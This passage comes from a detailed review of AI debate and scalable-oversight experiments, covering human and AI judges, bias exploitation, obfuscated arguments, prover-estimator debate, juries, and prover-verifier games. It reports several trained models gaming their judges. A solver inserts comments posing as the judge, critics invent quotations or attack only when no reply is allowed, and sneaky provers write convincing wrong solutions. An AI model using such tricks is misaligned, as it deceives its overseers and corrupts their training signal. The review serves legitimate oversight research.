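### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the debates about science fiction stories had no prior opinion about the answers. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o played the advisers in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and could cite reference sources.

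Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, which could be chance (*p* = 0.2).

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who began with a right answer but little confidence in it, 11.8% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 40.7% after a consultancy. The gap was smaller but still clear among more confident judges. Judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it about as often with either method.

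The published breakdown also shows how much judges' accuracy in consultancy fell when the consultant was assigned a wrong answer. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. By the formula above, consultancy would have matched debate in judge accuracy if consultants had been right about 70% of the time.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

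Carro and colleagues tested people on subjects they knew little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and pictures of black holes. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the government paid for exploratory research but lost interest after deciding that such flights were not viable.

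Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants. It had no text that the judge couldn't see, so its advantage over the judge came from its knowledge and its skill at arguing. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Carro and colleagues had required the dishonest debater to argue as if no one had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which may have made its case easier to refute than a lie it chose itself.

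The 507 participants in five experiments first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance whether humans had developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read three rounds of debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after | Change in points |
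|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3* |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | +7.9 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 |

(An asterisk marks the only change that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The groups in the detailed results add up to 493 people.)

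Carro and colleagues conclude that debate makes people more accurate and consultancy does not.

### How much the debates helped

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% probably exaggerates the benefit, because guessing gives 50% and this group happened to start below that. With only 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from about 47% to 67%, so that figure alone does not clearly show that the group did better than guessing. Most of the gain came from people with wrong general beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below chance.

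The debates evidently helped people tell the true statement from the false one. After the debate, 35% of the participants who had started out wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had started out right. If confused participants had simply guessed again, accuracy would also have drifted towards 50%, but they would have given up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

The two experiments with discussions provide more evidence, because their participants also read a debate and chose again before discussing it. Across the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is smaller than the 16-point one, but it is much less likely to be due to chance, and the final accuracy is clearly above 50%.

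It is less certain that debate beats consultancy. The tests behind the conclusion compare each group with its own starting point, and a significant rise in only one group does not show that the groups differ. A direct comparison of final accuracy, 57.6% against 48.8%, gives a *p*-value of about 0.25, or about 0.11 when all 324 people who read debates are included. The changes in accuracy differ more clearly (*p* ≈ 0.03), but the debate group had more mistakes to correct, and the *p*-value rises to about 0.10 when all 324 are included. Average pay also varied, from £11.48 an hour for consultancy to £16.93 for the main debate experiment, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

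The difference is much clearer among people who started out right. Consultants talked 44% of them (18 of 41) into the wrong answer, while only 16% (25 of 157) switched after reading a debate. People who started out wrong corrected themselves at similar rates, 41% after a consultancy and 35% after a debate. So debate helped mainly by keeping people from being talked out of a right answer. Rahman and colleagues' judges behaved in the same way. The design partly explains this pattern, because somebody always defends the true statement in a debate, while a consultant does so only half the time.

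One group answered its final question on a different point within the same subject. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Their final accuracy of 58.4% was close to the main debate group's, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. This evidence is weak because the true difference between the groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

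Consultancy also gave people false confidence. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate group, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. After debates, confident verdicts were more reliable than others. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Developers could train only on the confident verdicts, but at that threshold they would have to discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

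### Votes and discussions among judges

Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, or giving better judges more weight. Carro and colleagues tried both by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest in the human experiments, but this was a difference of only two groups.

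The benefit of voting is about what one would expect from arithmetic. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

By this calculation, a vote raises the 58.6% accuracy that people reached after reading a debate to 63%, but lowers the 48.5% they started with to 48%. A vote therefore helps only if judges are right more often than wrong. Groups in which most members had the wrong general belief reached only 41.7%, or 44.4% with weighting. The groups reused verdicts from the other experiments, so their results do not independently confirm that debate works.

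Discussing the debate made people more confident but not clearly more accurate. Groups of two to four people discussed it in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other people discussed it with two AI models, each arguing for a different statement. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence also rose.

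### AI models as judges

AI judges would be cheaper than people, but they benefited less reliably from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments, which used judge models weaker than the debaters.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4%* |
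| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.)

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as with the hidden stories, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

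To imitate people with misconceptions, the researchers also told models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it was assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions. Rahman and colleagues had more success with models that imitated their human participants. These models were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves.

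Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven did not reliably help. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed different models and personas, but it did not help when the judges were copies of one model. When three copies had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right.

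The smallest models' judgments also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The researchers controlled the order and showed each debate both ways, but debaters choose their own words, and one trained to win could learn which words sway a judge regardless of the truth.

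## When debaters win by exploiting the judge

Debate favours honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. But debaters earn their reward by persuading the judge, which they can do without a sound argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater could win votes by presenting much the same evidence in a different style.

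### Rewriting one side

The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. For each story, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In the altered debates, a model rewrote only one side's arguments to be wordier, more technical or fallacious, or to exploit *anchoring*, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. The rewriting favoured the innocent suspect's accuser as often as the culprit's.

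Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without reading the story, and earned a bonus for picking the culprit. Rewriting one side's text moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is measured from a neutral starting point, so a side's share of the votes was about 17 points higher when the researchers had rewritten its text than when they had rewritten its opponent's.

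The estimated shift was 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for wordiness. None of these was statistically significant on its own, and the study was too small to rank them. The wordier versions also included an extra supporting reason, so length may not explain all of their effect.

A shift of 8.6 points could cancel the benefit of a debate. In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, people were right 57.6% of the time after reading debates about unfamiliar technologies. If the dishonest debater alone used such a style, and it worked as well on those subjects as on detective stories, their accuracy would fall to 49%, no better than guessing.

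Few judges noticed the rewriting. When the researchers asked about it after the verdict, 30% correctly identified which side had been rewritten and 11% identified the style. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, but people may also be quicker to find fault with a side they have just voted against.

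Speaking order seemed to matter too. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, and only two stories used each order, so the gap could have arisen because the innocent suspect looked guiltier in two of the stories.

Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore come from arguments that had already swayed an AI judge, and the average wordy or technical argument might have less effect. Training also selects arguments that sway a judge, and far more thoroughly. But the researchers told the models which styles to use, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would discover them through training.

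Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may have been more careful readers, but the result fits the idea that judges do best when a dispute comes down to something they can check. A dishonest debater may be able to keep the dispute from reaching that point.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

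Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, even though neither could find the flaw. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

In the earlier debate about prime numbers, Bob could count the primes himself, so he always knew which half of Alice's total was wrong. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which the honest debater can't tell which claim is wrong. The debate is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater can use a test to prove that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know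 which, and that is much harder than proving that one exists.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments there were also long, and an error in any step could invalidate them. One debater tells the judge that the argument probably contains no serious error and the other says that it probably does, but neither can point to one.

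Checking a few steps at random seldom helps. If $f$ of an argument's $n$ steps are flawed and the judge checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one flaw is roughly

$$1-\left(1-\frac{f}{n}\right)^k$$

For an argument with 1,000 steps, the chances are as follows.

| Flawed steps | Judge checks 10 steps | Judge checks 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | almost 100% |

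Suppose each wrong argument has one flaw, and the judge checks ten steps at random and rejects an argument only after finding an error. The judge will accept every right argument and 99% of wrong ones, for a discrimination of 0.01. Random checks are useful if the argument is short or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion wrong.

The judge must also be very sure about each step. Two of the honest physics arguments had about 30 steps each and were less than half finished. If a complete argument has 60 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 55%. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which they think is probably too much to expect.

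Their result also weakens the analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge could settle any question in the large class PSPACE, assuming the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with random checks allowed. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something after seeing many similar cases, but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

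### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

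Suppose the prover offers an argument with 1,000 steps, and the estimator knows that one is false but not which. In a simplified version of the method, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't pick out a step whose estimate is wrong, so hiding the flaw gives it no advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

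The most important assumption is *stability*, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. An honest argument that fails if any of its 1,000 steps fails is not stable. Even when every step is true, an estimator who gives each one a 99.9% chance of being true is off by only a tenth of a percentage point each time, and together those errors decide whether the conclusion seems proved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) notes that the method returns no answer to unstable questions. This makes it safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones.

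A prover can make an argument more stable by backing each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and relying on the majority, so that a small error about one piece seldom matters. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge cannot verify that the evidence is independent. The UK's AI Security Institute lists this verification problem among the open problems it wants researchers to work on.

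*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* argues that a prover could supply evidence that passes every independence check a judge could run, yet is correlated enough to make the majority vote unreliable. Its author does not work on debate and posted the argument so that specialists could check it. The ten manuals that copied the equal-transit story from one textbook pose the same problem if the judge does not know about the textbook.

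There is also some evidence that the method can fail in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models for prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They report that the incentives went wrong even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Blind spots and juries

Breaking an argument into simple claims helps only if people judge those claims correctly. According to Buhl and colleagues, random mistakes should average out over training, so the danger is systematic error, where a judge makes the same mistake whenever a certain kind of claim comes up. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to debaters finding a "bug" in the human judge. Debaters might also use bribes or threats, which would work as long as the judge believed them, even if the debaters could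 not carry them out.

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge is wrong about one simple claim in 100. If debates ended on random claims, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can choose among 200 lines of argument, each ending on a different claim, the chance that at least one ends in a blind spot is

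$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

This judge would be 99% accurate on a test of random claims. A debater who knew the judge's blind spots could still win most debates dishonestly, unless the opponent steered the debate away from them.

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, suggests juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors each misjudge 1% of claims and their errors are independent, the majority misjudges about 0.03%. The dishonest debater's chance of finding a winning line of argument then falls from 87% to about 6%. But if all three jurors make the same errors, the jury is no better than one juror.

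A jury can even do worse than its members. If each of 11 jurors independently has a 60% chance of being wrong about a claim, the majority will be wrong 75% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews theorems that show groups judge well under certain conditions. A jury of pilots who all learned about lift from the same faulty manual would not meet those conditions for a question about lift.

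Carro and colleagues found some support for using diverse juries of AI models. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones during discussion (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels that mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%).

Changing the debate itself might also help. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses partial protections and the choices developers can make about how to use counterarguments, when to consult people and how to train judges.

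### Training debaters against an AI judge

If a debater wins by happening to find a weakness in the judge, training can teach it to exploit that weakness regularly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces human raters. The solver was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, the smaller Flash Lite, was weaker than the trained solver, but it could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so it was not a complete nonexpert.

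In one-sided training, the judge read each solution and voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a critique of the solution before the vote. The critic's reward was the share of votes that the solver lost. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

During one-sided training, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from its peak, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. The solver learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

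With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for one-sided training and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded true answers directly. Debate's stability matters more in practice than its slightly higher peak, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of debate, though. The researchers trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could itself delay reward hacking, so determining how much of the stability came from the critic would require a one-sided run at the same pace.

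Debate training also worked only when the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, critics seldom conceded late in training, although their instructions were to confirm right answers.

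The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Critics invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. Replies had added little in Elasky and colleagues' study, where critics seldom invented flaws, so they may matter most when the judge is weak and the critic is dishonest.

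### When the critic learns to exploit the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained debaters on a similar task and found that the judge became less reliable.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens (several hundred words) |
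| Last speaker in main experiment | critic | critic |
| Judge's reliability | stable for much longer than without a critic | fell sharply after about 50 steps |
| Solver's accuracy | rose and stayed near its peak | rose |

In work by Wells and colleagues, the critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, they first agreed with the solver and then attacked the solution in their final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more right answers. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

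The solver's accuracy still rose, and with the weaker judge it rose further than in one-sided training. This makes sense if the judge remained more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a solver can still double its chance of a reward by being right. Critics who exploit the judge in this way cause false negatives, which usually do less harm in training than false positives. However, the published comparison used only one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for one-sided training.

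Wells and colleagues blame two features of their debates: the critic gained nothing by being honest, and it had the last word. But Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had both features, and its judge stayed reliable. The shorter critiques, the better judge or the harder problems may explain the difference, but neither study separates their effects.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model produce up to 20 answers to each of 10 programming problems and selected those that did best with the judge. When they selected from more answers, the chosen answers convinced the judge more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and also selecting the most successful critiques brought only small gains that could be due to chance. But Kenton and colleagues found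 in early tests that training with a critic that did not learn was no better than one-sided training.

A critic that knows the truth may still fail to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier set of debates about logic puzzles, in 2024. They examined 12 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong side, and the judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of these mistakes. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument.

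### What AI judges can show about people

Researchers train debaters against AI judges because people can't judge enough debates. Wells and colleagues generated 512 debates at each training step, or about 51,000 over 100 steps. To train debaters on human judgment at this scale, developers would need a model that imitates human judges. Buhl and colleagues point out that people may make systematic errors, and that the model may add systematic errors of its own when imitating them.

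Experiments with AI judges are good evidence about how a judge's predictable weaknesses affect training. A solver rewarded for convincing such a judge can learn to exploit those weaknesses, and a critic may either prevent this or exploit other weaknesses. The same should happen when the judge is a model that imitates people, if its weaknesses are also consistent.

Experiments with AI judges are weaker evidence about which tricks would work on people. A person would probably notice a solution written as if it came from the judge. People and AI judges do seem to share some weaknesses, since Liu and colleagues' altered debates swayed people after swaying at least one AI judge. But people never saw the versions that had failed to sway the AI judges, so the study can't show how well an AI judge's reaction predicts a person's.

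Judges with similar accuracy can also have different weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges without personas were right about 69.8% of the claims, compared with 70.1% for people. But Carro and colleagues' debates helped people while making several AI judges less accurate. A debater trained against one judge would learn that judge's blind spots, which might differ from another judge's.

There is one reason to expect the tricks would at least spread across subjects. Kenton and colleagues found that training a solver on an AI judge's verdicts raised its reward on new problems almost as much as on the training problems. When they rewarded true answers instead, the gap between new and training problems was much larger. They suggest this is because the judge makes similar errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

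Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues had people judge their debates. Researchers could test whether such tricks work on people as well as AI judges by showing people debates from before and after training, much as Wen and colleagues did with answers from before and after RLHF.

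## Checks that do not depend on how convincing the explanation is

A nonexpert who judges an explanation by how convincing it sounds can be misled by a model that has learned to write persuasively. In some protocols, the judge instead answers a narrower question, such as whether a cited page contains a stated figure, whether two sentences contradict each other, or whether a program produces the right output. People can often answer such questions even when they cannot assess the whole explanation.

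### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in the end in nine of them. When participants tried again and could challenge ChatGPT or ask for a different explanation, they gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Opening a source was more useful. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after checking a source.

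In the main experiment, 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI model that was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Discrimination |
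|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.03 |

(The last two columns follow from the acceptance rates. Discrimination is negative without sources because the wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.)

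Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but protected much less against wrong answers when accompanied by an explanation.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer more often than those who ignored the links (37.0% compared with 24.2%), but they still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Discrimination was 0.19 among people who clicked and about zero among the rest, although those who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

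Readers can also take links as a sign of quality. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might make an answer seem credible without helping anyone catch the error.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though simple arithmetic or careful reading would have refuted them. They accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations, but since only three questions had contradictions, other differences between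 the questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. But training can remove contradictions while leaving the errors, as it did with Wen and colleagues' reading model.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared explanations with the evidence itself. It split 80 people into five groups and had them judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true. One group saw passages from Wikipedia, and another saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages.

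| Shown with the claim | Accuracy, all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanations saved time and led to about the same accuracy overall, but people who relied on them missed more of ChatGPT's errors. Showing arguments for both verdicts, or adding the passages to the explanation, reduced this problem, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone.

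ChatGPT was right about 78% of these claims. Based on the figures in the table, explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. A better model would therefore make explanations look better on average, even if readers were no better at noticing its remaining errors.

### What other people say about a source

A judge can leave a page and find out what others say about its publisher, instead of studying the page more closely. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites and look up social and political issues. The historians and students tended to stay on a site, and features such as official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact checkers glanced at the site, opened new browser tabs to investigate it, and reached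 better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time. Wineburg had expected the historians and students to be experts at this, since historians "sleuth for a living" (Stanford News, 2017).

The study shows that being highly educated and reading carefully are not enough. But it was small, and fact checkers differ from historians in more than their reading habits, so it does not establish how much other people would gain from learning the technique.

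Lateral reading would work well for the student pilot. A search for the equal transit time explanation leads to NASA's page about why it is wrong, and the student needs no aerodynamics to see that NASA rejects it. But this works only because other people have already examined the claim. There may be no commentary yet on a new technical result or on an explanation that a model has just written. The judge can then look up only the parts that appear elsewhere, and a false step may not be among them.

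### Splitting an explanation into steps

The manual's account of lift consists of five claims.

1. The path over the wing is longer than the path under it.
2. The two streams of air take the same time to reach the back edge.
3. The air above must therefore move faster.
4. Faster air has lower pressure.
5. The difference in pressure lifts the wing.

The student can measure the wing to check the first claim, work out the third from the first two and look up the fourth. Nothing in the manual supports the second claim. Splitting the explanation shows the student that this claim needs evidence, but it takes evidence such as Babinsky's film of the smoke to show that the claim is false.

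Software can do some of this checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes FActScore, which splits a text into individual facts and compares each with a knowledge source, and ProgramFC, which breaks a complicated claim into simpler questions. It also describes a less successful experiment from 2020, in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

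Small mistakes add up when a judge accepts an explanation only if every step passes. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones, each wrong explanation has one wrong step, and the verdicts are independent.

| Steps | Right explanations accepted | Wrong explanations accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 24% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 36% | 11% | 0.25 |

With 20 steps, the judge rejects most correct explanations as well as most wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that the list includes the inferences. An explanation made only of true facts can still be wrong if those facts do not support its conclusion.

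### Running a program on test cases

A person who cannot read code can still run a program and compare its output with the right answer. This catches errors no matter how well the program's explanation is written, but only on the inputs the person tries.

Random tests, like random checks of an argument's steps, find widespread faults more easily than rare ones. A program that fails on 78% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing two random tests. A judge needs 29 random tests, all passed, to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out one above 1%.

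People seldom choose tests at random. The wrong program in Wen and colleagues' example passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, so two tests drawn at random from that set would have exposed it about 93% of the time. But it passed every test the evaluators wrote. Simple tests tend to resemble each other, and a program can handle simple inputs while failing on long lists, empty ones or unusual combinations.

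The judge also needs to know the right output, which is easy for a program that sorts names but hard for one that predicts the airflow over a wing. Sometimes a nonexpert can instead check that the answer has a property the right one must have. For example, someone who can't solve an equation can substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides match.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

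Developers can train models to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scored how likely they were to be right. The verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

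The game has two goals, *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects wrong solutions, even when a prover of the same kind has written them to fool it. Real models can only approximate these goals, with a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate.

Each round of training has three steps.

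1. The verifier learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions to score the right ones higher. The researchers know the correct answer to every problem.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In its helpful role it tries to write right solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role it tries to write convincing wrong ones.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the data that will train the verifier in the next round.

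Both models start each round from their original state, so only the verifier's data changes between rounds. In the version that worked best, the reward for a solution depended on how its score compared with the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem.

| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, score above average | points above average | minus the points above average |
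| Wrong, score above average | minus the points above average | points above average |
| Any solution with a below-average score | −1 | −1 |

A trick that fools one verifier becomes training data for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

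Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited too. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 verdicts. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been with the untrained prover's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than it had before training.

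Training on correctness alone made solutions much harder to judge. The prover began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, although its answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with less optimised ones. The game therefore mainly prevented this loss of clarity, and there is little sign that it made solutions clearer than they were at the start.

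The evidence that people also struggle with sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors caught fewer errors in solutions from later rounds. But they judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. In the same pilot, people got no clear benefit when the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, a setup that resembles ordinary RLHF.

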